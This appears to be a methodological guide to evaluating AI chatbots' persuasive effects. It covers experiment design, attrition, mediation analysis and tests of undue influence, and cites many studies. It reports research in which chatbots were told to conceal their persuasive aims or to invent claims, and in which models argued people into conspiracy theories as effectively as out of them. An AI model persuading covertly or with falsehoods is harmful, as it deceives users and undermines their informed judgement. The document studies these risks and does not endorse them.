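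The evaluator then has to choose what the control group does. A neutral conversation, such as the one about cooking, fails as a control if it strays onto the subject under test. For example, a participant who asks for a recipe might mention the traffic on the way to the supermarket and prompt the AI to discuss congestion, so the evaluator should search the control transcripts for mentions of the subject. The evaluator can also add a second comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned some people to human persuaders, so they could estimate both how far the AI moved opinion and how much further it moved opinion than an expert did.

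### After the conversation

The evaluator then immediately repeats the same questions, before asking for any explanations. Some people will have left by this time, which researchers call attrition. Attrition does little harm if the people who leave are similar in both groups. But an argumentative chatbot may drive away the people it fails to persuade, which would make it look more effective than it was.

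Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in the invented road-pricing group had quit in annoyance, and their support would not have changed. If the whole group's average shift was 13 points, the other 900 must have moved 14.4 on average. An evaluator who analysed only those 900 would report a treatment effect of 12.4 points instead of 11. A difference between the groups in drop-out rates, or in the first ratings of those who stayed, is a warning sign of this bias.

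Between 3.5% and 5% of participants who had found a partner dropped out of each of Hackenburg and colleagues' four studies. In the first two, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. The researchers dealt with this by calculating Lee bounds, which show how much difference the missing people could have made:

1. Work out how much larger a share of one group stayed than of the other.
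2. Remove that excess from the fuller group, taking out the people with the highest scores, and calculate the effect.
3. Put them back, remove the people with the lowest scores instead, and calculate it again.

If being in one group can only make people more likely to stay, the true effect on people who would have stayed in either group lies between the two results. The AI outperformed the human persuaders at both ends of the range.

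Ceiling effects can also hide a chatbot's persuasiveness. A participant who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so a chatbot tested mainly on keen cyclists might seem unpersuasive even if it could move most drivers by 11. The signs are many second ratings at exactly 100 and smaller shifts among people who started higher. Recruiting people from across the scale avoids most of the problem. Asking a harder question also helps, such as whether the participant would support the plan if it cost twice as much.

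People who guess what the researcher wants and oblige are harder to deal with, because the control group has fewer clues to guess from. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking for the second rating in what looks like an unrelated survey. They can also test for it by telling a random half of the participants which result they hope for and checking whether that half gives higher ratings. If an open hint makes no difference, a vague suspicion probably doesn't either. Comparing two persuaders also helps, because both groups have heard someone argue for the policy and have similar reasons to oblige. In the debater and canvasser study, participants weren't told whether their partner was human, so the AI's lead over experts is harder to attribute to politeness than its lead over a neutral chat.

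### How precise the 11 points are

Even a well-run test would give a slightly different result with different participants. To estimate how different, the evaluator needs to know how much individual changes vary. In the invented test, the standard deviation of the change is 20 points in each group, which means that people typically differ from their group's average change by about that much. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated treatment effect is likely to stray from the true one by chance, is

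√(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000) = √0.8 ≈ 0.9

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

11 ± 1.96 × 0.894 ≈ 9.2 to 12.8

If the evaluator repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would widen to about 5.5 to 16.5. Asking for a rating beforehand narrows it. If the ratings themselves had a standard deviation of 30 and the evaluator compared only the second ones, the estimate would still be 63 − 52 = 11, but the interval with the original group sizes would widen to about 8.4 to 13.6.

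The interval describes the average effect, and individual results vary far more. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the road-pricing group ended up less supportive than they started. That doesn't mean the chatbot put them off, because about 46% of the cooking group also became less supportive. The interval also doesn't account for attrition or obliging answers. In the example where 100 annoyed people left, the evaluator would have calculated an equally narrow interval around the wrong estimate.

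### Measuring an action

People can say they support something and do nothing about it, so the next step is to give them a chance to act. In the road-pricing test, the evaluator could offer to submit a comment to the city's consultation on participants' behalf, or let them give part of their payment to a campaign on either side. This shows whether the AI influenced their actions as well as their ratings. Participants also have to give up more to please the researcher than they would by changing a rating. The evaluator can't assume actions will follow ratings, since an earlier experiment found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on petition signing.

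The action used to measure behaviour has to be real. Carrillo and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity, which costs them nothing and is therefore closer to another opinion question. The action also can't be so easy that everyone does it or so demanding that nobody does, because then it couldn't reveal any influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and real donations. In their first three studies, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals with an AI system or a human. The humans included champion debaters, who could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000, and professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion about 6 points further than either group. Coaching the debaters narrowed their gap to about 4 points.

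For the fourth study, the researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant talked with a canvasser, an AI system or, in the control group, an AI about something neutral, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

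The AI also brought in more donors, and its donors gave more on average. The comparison of donor numbers is as sound as the overall result because it includes everyone. The comparison of gift sizes is weaker because the AI and the canvassers may have persuaded different kinds of people to give, and random assignment doesn't make the two groups of donors alike. Evaluators should therefore rely mainly on the average donation across everyone, including those who gave nothing.

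The researchers had given participants the money minutes earlier, and people may give away a windfall more easily than their savings. The canvassers also had to type, though much of their experience was in talking to people. The result is good evidence that an AI can get people to give up a small sum in a text chat, but much weaker evidence about larger gifts or votes.

### Returning weeks later

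The last step is to ask participants again after some time has passed, because a change of view that ends with the conversation matters less than one that lasts until the participant votes. The best delay depends on the decision. If the city votes on road pricing in six weeks, the evaluator should ask again in six weeks. The control group has to return too, because public opinion can change a great deal in the meantime.

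In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back.

| Effect compared with the control group | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, straight after the conversation | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Opinion, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, which could be chance |
| Donation from a £1 bonus, straight after | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| Donation from a new £1 bonus, about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable |

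Both rows on opinion cover the same people, those who came back. This avoids the common mistake of comparing everyone's first results with the later results of only those who returned. Return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups in the opinion studies.

The researchers argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 points that lasted, since few people would remember what they had once said to please a stranger. The argument applies less well to the other 11 points, which could be real persuasion that wore off or could include politeness that people no longer felt any need for. The follow-up can't separate the two. The lack of an effect on donations doesn't settle it either, because people who were persuaded may have forgotten the argument for giving.

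The evaluator also has to decide when to tell participants that the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. If they learn this straight after the conversation, the later rating will measure the combined effect of the conversation and the revelation. Waiting until after the final rating avoids this, but it is hard to justify if the chatbot has told people anything false. Those participants should get a correction at once. A single follow-up can't show what happens when people keep talking to the chatbot. That takes a longer study, such as Kalla's eight-week field experiment.

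Lasting effects are small enough that the evaluator has to plan for them from the start. If the invented 11-point effect faded as much as the AI's effect on opinion did in the follow-up, about 1.5 points would remain. If all 1,000 people in each group returned, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 3.3, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the effect had disappeared. They would need about 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

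## Finding the cause by changing the conversation

To find out whether facts or friendliness changed people's minds, an evaluator can remove one of them from randomly chosen conversations and measure how much less people's views change. Participants don't have to explain why they changed their minds. The evaluator uses the same before-and-after ratings, but compares versions of the persuasive chatbot with each other as well as with the cooking chat. Researchers have now run many experiments of this kind, and the results support the answer "the facts convinced me" more than research on religious converts would suggest.

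### The second round of the invented test

The road-pricing chatbot in the first round was friendly and full of figures, so its 11-point effect could have come from the friendliness or the figures. For the second round, the evaluator writes four versions, friendly or cool and with or without facts, and randomly assigns 1,000 people to each and another 1,000 to a conversation about cooking. The versions without facts still argue for the plan, but only in general terms, such as how pleasant quieter streets would be. The cool versions are polite and brisk.

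| Invented effects, compared with the cooking chat | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Without facts | 2 points | 7 points |
| With facts | 6 points | 11 points |

Facts add 4 points whether the chatbot is cool (6 − 2) or warm (11 − 7). Warmth adds 5 points with or without facts. The other 2 of the 11 points come from hearing any case for the plan.

If people's changes vary as much as they did in the first round, the 95% intervals are about 2.8 to 5.2 points for facts and 3.8 to 6.2 points for warmth. The 1-point gap could then easily be chance, so the evaluator shouldn't report that warmth had a larger effect than facts. But warmth clearly had an effect, which would have been hard to guess from people's own explanations, since only 5% mentioned the chatbot's manner.

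Of the people moved by the full version, 70% again credit the facts. Of the people moved by the warm version without facts, 40% also credit the facts, though their version wasn't supposed to contain any. Some of them may use "facts" loosely to mean any argument, and the evaluator should search the transcripts in case the chatbot included a figure by mistake. Even so, many people evidently give this answer whether or not they heard any facts.

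The 70% and the 40% describe different kinds of people, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that facts persuaded 30% of people. The full version persuaded some people who wouldn't have changed their minds without facts, and the other group doesn't include them.

The effects in this example add up, but real ones may not. Suppose the full version still moved people 11 points, but facts alone and warmth alone each moved them only 2, the same as the version with neither. An evaluator who removed one component at a time would credit each with 9 points, and one who added them one at a time would credit neither with any effect. Both would miss that the components only work together, which is called an interaction. Finding an interaction requires testing all four versions, and estimating it as precisely as the average effect of facts takes four times as many participants.

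In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. It was either neutral or warm (greetings, praise and emojis), and it either explained things plainly or drew analogies with the participant's job or hobbies. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive on its own, but combining them brought its persuasiveness back up, though not above that of the plain, neutral version.

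The 5 points for warmth come from an invented example, so they are not an estimate of warmth's usual effect. Emojis and "Great question" may also imitate warmth poorly.

### Removing facts and adding them

The most direct way to test whether facts matter is to remove them from the conversation. Costello and colleagues did this in an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of their conspiracy dialogues. Belief still fell when participants had to debate the AI, when the AI kept its answers short, and when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version without counterevidence had no effect. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand, one of the researchers, also described a follow-up in which the AI did just as well without politeness and rapport-building.

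This is good evidence that the dialogues depended on facts, but weaker evidence that nothing else mattered. Each version had only about 160 participants if the groups were equal. If their changes varied as much as those in the road-pricing test, a comparison between two versions would have a margin of error of more than 4 points, so style could still have had a small effect. An AI that has to dispute a conspiracy theory without mentioning any evidence may also sound evasive, which could put people off.

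Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether facts persuade people by instructing AI models to use more of them. Across three experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts, which are written instructions for how to behave. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were, for example, to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing.

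The prompt asking for facts and evidence moved people the most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and some established techniques, including appeals to moral values, did worse than no technique. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than a point.

The 2.3-point advantage of the facts prompt is the effect of asking for more facts, not the whole effect of using them, since models given the basic prompt used some too. The conspiracy experiment compared some facts with none, so the much larger difference there isn't surprising.

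The researchers also counted fact-checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. That correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts it was very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). The researchers also observed the number of claims rather than assigning it. They can be confident that the facts prompt was more persuasive, but they can only infer that the extra claims were the reason.

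Inferences like this can be wrong. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments in which every participant got personalised messages, and a later analysis picked out personalisation as the most effective tactic. When the researchers ran a fourth experiment in which some people got no personalisation, they found no significant difference.

Facts may also need a conversation to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a similar advantage. Days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, a conversation with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with a control group that either read a fact sheet or discussed something irrelevant. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in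 *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. An evaluator can test whether facts alone would have been enough by adding a group that reads the chatbot's main claims on a page.

### Changing who seems to be speaking

People might believe a chatbot's facts because they think machines are knowledgeable or impartial. To test this, researchers keep the chatbot the same and change what they tell people about it.

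*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which participants read AI-written messages about policies. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the message and others that an AI had. In each group, about nine in ten or more believed what they were told. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The effect was 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

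Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking with either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like style. Neither the label nor the style significantly affected how much people's conspiracy beliefs fell. But Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that people in her experiment changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking with a human expert.

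*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest difference, in a study of 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

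Part of that gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human. This removed suspicious people from the human-label group but kept equally suspicious people in the AI-label group, who had no false label to doubt. The researchers point out that the remaining people may have been unusually gullible. Evaluators can avoid this problem by analysing all participants in their assigned groups, although this tends to make a real effect look smaller.

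None of the four studies found that people were more easily persuaded when they thought they were dealing with an AI. Chatbots therefore don't seem to be persuasive because of a reputation for objectivity. It is less clear whether a human label makes them more persuasive. The label may matter more for health, as Ballot and colleagues suggest, or now that people have grown warier of AI.

Researchers can also vary social influences other than the apparent speaker, such as whether participants watch someone else being persuaded. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested this in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, where an AI agent encouraged 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu took part as a fellow listener. Yuu raised doubts at first, then was either persuaded in the third exchange or never persuaded. Some participants had a friendly chat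 with Yuu beforehand.

| Group | Change in eating goals, compared with no Yuu (5-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Friendly chat first, and Yuu came round | +0.27, not significant |
| No chat first, and Yuu came round | −0.16, not significant |
| Friendly chat first, and Yuu never came round | −0.36, significant |

The title overstates this result. People changed more when Yuu was persuaded than when it stayed doubtful, at least after a friendly chat. But they did not reliably change more with a persuaded Yuu than with no Yuu, so the clearest finding is that a doubtful companion made people harder to persuade.

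Participants also reread the conversation afterwards and rated how far they had accepted the argument at each point. Their ratings jumped when Yuu agreed, but they may well have placed their own change of mind there because they could see Yuu agree in the text.

### From opinions to signatures

Facts might change what people say but not be the best way to get them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

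In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and the average donation to the organisation behind it by 8p. In the second, with 9,950 participants, they raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

The first experiment compared 15 versions of the conversation, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of prompt. The second compared eight strategies. After the conversation, people rated how much new information they had learned, and the researchers checked whether versions with higher average ratings had larger effects.

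| | Support for the petition | Signing the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with self-reported learning, 15 versions | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| Correlation with self-reported learning, 8 strategies | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| First experiment: effect of the facts prompt | 0.20 standard deviations | 12 percentage points |
| First experiment: effect of other prompts | 0.07 standard deviations | 13 percentage points |

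The versions that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, but were no better at getting signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

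These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people. Suppose a version full of facts raises everyone's learning rating from 50 to 70 and moves everyone's opinion by 6 points instead of 2. Learning ratings and persuasion then rise together from one version to the other. But within each version, the people who say they learned the most may have moved no further than anyone else. An evaluator therefore can't use the 0.87 to decide whether to believe a particular participant who says she changed her mind because she learned something.

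The correlations with signing are also uncertain because there were so few versions to compare. By a standard approximation, the −0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.62 to 0.39, and the −0.16 with one from −0.78 to 0.61. The random assignment of prompts provides better evidence, and it shows that facts had no advantage over other strategies for getting signatures. This doesn't mean facts were useless, since even the weakest strategy persuaded about one person in six to sign who otherwise wouldn't have.

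The researchers offer a plausible explanation. Opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who had. Opponents may need reasons, whereas supporters may just need to be asked. A road-pricing chatbot could therefore fill the city's consultation with comments from cyclists who already support the plan, without changing anyone's opinion of it.

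Participants were good at describing the conversation they had just had. They rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as strong emotion or a concrete plan, and most strategies scored highest on the effect they were meant to produce. But participants could describe the conversation well without knowing what made them sign. A participant in the facts group could accurately report that she had learned a lot and then signed, but wrongly conclude that she would have been less likely to sign after a conversation with fewer facts.

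These results count against the analogy between changes of opinion and religious conversion. If attachment were the main cause of persuasion in short AI conversations, removing the evidence from the conspiracy dialogues should have made little difference. Information seems to matter a great deal when a chatbot changes someone's opinion in ten minutes, and people who say the information persuaded them are often right about the kind of cause.

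They could still be right by luck, since an outsider would also guess "the facts". Facts may matter less to someone who has talked with the same chatbot for weeks.

### Reasons or a sign of competence

Facts can persuade people in two different ways. One participant might learn that a road charge cut traffic in another city and count that in the plan's favour. Another might lose track after the tenth figure, decide that the chatbot must know what it's talking about, and defer to it. Both could truthfully say that the facts convinced them, even though the second participant didn't weigh those facts as reasons for the plan.

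Some evidence points towards competence. With the facts prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in the 2025 study lasted nine minutes on average. Few people could weigh 25 claims in that time. Only 62% of the claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones.

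False claims don't seem to be especially persuasive in themselves. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts prompt. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

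*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether false claims persuade people. In experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief in the theory as at reducing it. Evidently, a chatbot's claims don't have to be good reasons to persuade people. But this doesn't show that people deferred to the chatbot, because someone who can't check a false claim may still think it over carefully and treat it as a reason.

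An evaluator could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the claims as well as their number. In the road-pricing test, the chatbot might make 5 or 20 claims, either strong or weak. A strong claim could be that a similar charge shortened journeys in a comparable city, while a weak one could be true but irrelevant, such as the number of traffic lights in the city. Other people would rate the claims beforehand to confirm which were strong, and the evaluator would keep the tone and length of the conversation the same.

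| Change to the chatbot | If claims work as reasons | If claims are a sign of competence |
|---|---|---|
| More strong claims | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| More weak claims | Little change, or less persuasion | More persuasion |
| Strong claims instead of weak ones | Much more persuasion | Little change |

The test needs weak claims to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same result when many good claims are compared with a few. Both explanations are probably partly right, since some people pay closer attention than others.

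Asking people to rate their opinions again later may give another clue to why they changed their minds. Yazan and colleagues describe an influential theory in psychology, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that careful thought produces lasting changes of opinion and superficial cues produce temporary ones. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The theory implies that at least some people thought carefully about what GPT-4o told them, although it could be wrong about chatbots.

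### Why mediation analysis can mislead

All these extra versions are expensive, so an evaluator may be tempted by a shortcut. After a single experiment, the evaluator could ask people how much they learned and how much they trusted the chatbot, then calculate how much of the effect came through each. Learning and trust are possible mediators, which are steps between an influence and its outcome. The calculation is called mediation analysis, and a common form of it has three steps:

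1. Estimate how much the influence changed the mediator.
2. Among people who received the same influence, estimate how much the outcome differs between those with more and less of the mediator.
3. Multiply the two.

Bullock, Green and Ha explained in 2010 why mediation analysis can give the wrong answer even in a well-run experiment. The researcher randomly assigns the influence but not the mediator, so the link between the mediator and the outcome is only a correlation, and some other factor may have affected both.

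Self-reported mediators add another problem, because a change of mind can affect what people report. Suppose the two invented chatbots with facts, which moved people 6 points when cool and 11 when warm, both gave everyone the same facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each person moved either 20 points or not at all, and that nobody in the cooking group moved. The cool chatbot then moved 30% of people and the warm one 55%. Finally, suppose that everyone who moved said "I learned a lot", because that seemed the natural explanation, and that nobody else said it.

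1. Warmth raised the share saying they had learned a lot from 30% to 55%, an increase of 0.25.
2. With either chatbot, people who said they had learned a lot moved 20 points more than people who didn't.
3. The apparent effect of warmth through learning is 0.25 × 20 = 5 points.

The analysis attributes all 5 points of warmth's effect to learning, when none of them came from it. In a less extreme case, where 80% of the people who moved and 20% of the others said they had learned a lot, the analysis would still attribute about 1.7 of the 5 points to learning. Recruiting more people would not correct the error, and would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

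Asking about learning before the second rating wouldn't solve this, because people's minds may already have changed by then. Even a perfect test of what people learned wouldn't show that the learning changed their minds, because attentive, open-minded people may both learn more and change their minds more easily.

Multiplying average effects can also mislead. Suppose the chatbot teaches half the participants a fact they don't care about, while the other half would care about it but already knew it. On average, the chatbot increases learning, and learning would change people's minds. Multiplying these two averages gives a positive estimate of persuasion through learning, even though nobody changed their mind that way.

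Ballot and colleagues ran a mediation analysis to explain why the human label worked better. People rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and neutrality appeared to account for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the labels. But participants gave those ratings after the debate, so being persuaded may have led them to rate their opponent as more neutral. The researchers raise the same doubt about their measure of whether people thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs.

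The better approach is to change the mediator by experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with perceived neutrality in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In their study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly warned some of them that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut the change in belief by 28%. Because the warning came first, the change in belief can't have caused the warning.

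That still doesn't prove that neutrality was the mediator. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. Their views may have shifted less because they trusted the chatbot less, because the warning stirred up party loyalty, or because arguing gave them more time to think of objections. The evaluator can be confident that the warning reduced persuasion, but less confident about why.

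### Why a prompt rarely changes only one thing

An instruction to a chatbot has the same problem. In the road-pricing test, "warm" and "cool" are whole styles of conversation that differ in several ways. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reproduces a warmth prompt from earlier research that tells the AI to act like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings, offer reassurance, write informally and say "we". If an AI with this prompt is more persuasive, people might be responding to its empathy, its agreement with them, or its plainer English.

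The same prompt tells the AI to change only its communication style, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with users. A warm road-pricing chatbot might therefore change its claims as well as its tone. The facts prompt also changes more than the number of facts, since accuracy dropped too.

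The evaluator can get closer to changing one thing at a time by separating what the chatbot says from how it says it. Yazan and colleagues supplied the arguments in advance. Ballot and colleagues had one AI model write each reply and another rewrite it in a more human style. The road-pricing evaluator could have one model make the case and a second rewrite it in a warm or cool tone. Comparing the transcripts would then show whether the versions differed in length, number of claims or anything else that should have stayed the same.

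Some differences between the conversations will remain, because people respond differently to a friendly chatbot and so give it different things to answer. If its warmth leads people to ask more questions and they hear more facts as a result, the effect of those facts is part of the effect of warmth. But if the warm chatbot volunteered more facts from the start, comparing the two versions isn't a fair test of warmth.

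Writing several prompts for each version also helps. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues drew some of the prompts at random from a pool of 200, so those results didn't depend on one choice of words. If ten different warm prompts all added about 5 points in the road-pricing test, the evaluator could reasonably attribute the gain to warmth. If only the prompts that praised the user had this effect, the evaluator should test praise by itself.

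## Testing whether the influence was undue

In the hypothetical road-pricing test, the evaluator has found that facts and warmth both raised support for the plan, but not whether either did so improperly. Participants' explanations can't show this, because most would credit the facts whatever had changed their minds. The evaluator can instead reveal the chatbot's purpose, have it argue for false conclusions as well as true ones, compare its effect with that of informed discussion, or withdraw the facts that people say convinced them. These tests don't require participants to know what changed their minds, but each can give the wrong answer.

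### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

If hiding a purpose makes influence undue, an evaluator can reveal the purpose and measure how much of the influence remains. In a test of this kind of intent disclosure, everyone talks with the same chatbot, but only a randomly chosen group is told what the chatbot has been instructed to make them believe or do.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, then had a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to argue for the policy using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade the participant. It wasn't told which disclosure the participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to it.

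| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, as in most earlier experiments on who people think they are talking to. At least 98% of participants in every group realised they had talked with an AI, so they learned little from the label. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A chatbot could comply with that rule and be as persuasive as before.

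Revealing the purpose and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure, after statistical adjustment (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). Whether this halved the chatbot's effect is less certain, because every group talked with a persuasive chatbot, so we don't know how much ratings would have risen without one. If they would have risen by 2 points, as they did in the invented cooking group, disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about three-fifths.

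Suppose, again with invented figures, that the road-pricing evaluator shows the chatbot's instructions to another 1,000 people, and the treatment effect falls from 11 points to 5. One interpretation is that the other 6 points depended on concealment. On this view, people were less wary because they took the chatbot for a neutral adviser, and they would have moved less had they known what it was doing.

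Another is that people sensibly discounted a one-sided source. A buyer who learns that a car dealer earns a commission should give less weight to the dealer's praise, even if every word is true, because the dealer has a reason to leave out the car's faults. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants seem to have responded roughly this way. Compared with people who saw no disclosure, those who saw the instructions said they had looked harder for flaws in the arguments and wrote slightly more messages, but they were not significantly angrier. However, they described their scrutiny after giving their second rating, so their answers can't show that scrutiny reduced the effect.

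The two interpretations are compatible. If knowing the chatbot's purpose would have made people sensibly cautious, hiding it led them to trust the chatbot more than they should have. The 6 points depended on concealment under either interpretation, so a standard that forbids hidden purposes would count them as undue. But the chatbot's arguments may still have been good. Disclosure might lead a participant to reject an accurate congestion figure simply because it came from a campaigner's chatbot, leaving her less well informed.

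To check whether people discount the chatbot's claims sensibly, the evaluator can vary the quality of the claims as well as the disclosure. If people do, disclosure should reduce the effect of vague or irrelevant claims more than the effect of specific claims they can verify. If it reduces both equally, people are probably reacting to the warning rather than weighing the arguments. The evaluator could also have an independent traffic expert confirm the chatbot's figures to a random half of the people who saw its instructions. If support in that half then rose by most of the missing 6 points, doubts about the source would explain the loss.

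Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these. The concealment may have mattered a great deal. The researchers presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, but only the people who saw the full disclosure learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal. Learning this could make someone suspicious of a perfectly good argument. An evaluator should therefore reveal the goal alone to one group and both the goal and the concealment to another. The size of the effect may also be unusual, since the researchers picked policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive.

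The 5 points that remain after disclosure may still reflect unfair influence. A participant who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her still doesn't know which of its figures are false. She may also under-report how far she moved, because the disclosure gives her a reason to look independent. Asking her to rate her opinion again in an apparently unrelated survey would help with the under-reporting.

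Timing also matters, because disclosure before the conversation changes how people listen. Disclosure afterwards tests whether people keep their new view once they know how they came to it, and only this directly tests the standard that influence is improper if people would reject it on reflection. But people may find it hard to discard an argument they have already absorbed, so the two tests could give quite different results.

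### Arguing for true and false conclusions

A chatbot that persuades by giving people good reasons should be more persuasive when it argues for something true, because true conclusions usually have better evidence. The evaluator can test this by randomly assigning the same chatbot to argue for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others.

Imagine 200 people who have no idea which of two answers to a factual question is right. A chatbot argues for the right answer with 100 of them and for the wrong answer with the other 100.

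| Invented results | Persuaded of the right answer | Persuaded of the wrong answer | Share of persuaded people who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal success | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| More success with the truth | 60 | 20 | 75% |

With equal success, the people who accepted the right answer would have been just as likely to accept the wrong one had the chatbot argued for it. The truth of the answer can't explain why the chatbot persuaded them. The evaluator can measure how much the truth helps by subtraction:

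truth advantage = shift towards a true conclusion − shift towards a false one

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of their work with GPT-4o, reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

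| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

The models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth unless they were instructed to be accurate. GPT-5.2 was an exception because it usually argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

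Participants' opinions of the arguments would have misled an evaluator. In the first experiment, people who heard the AI argue for the conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information than people who heard it argue against the theory.

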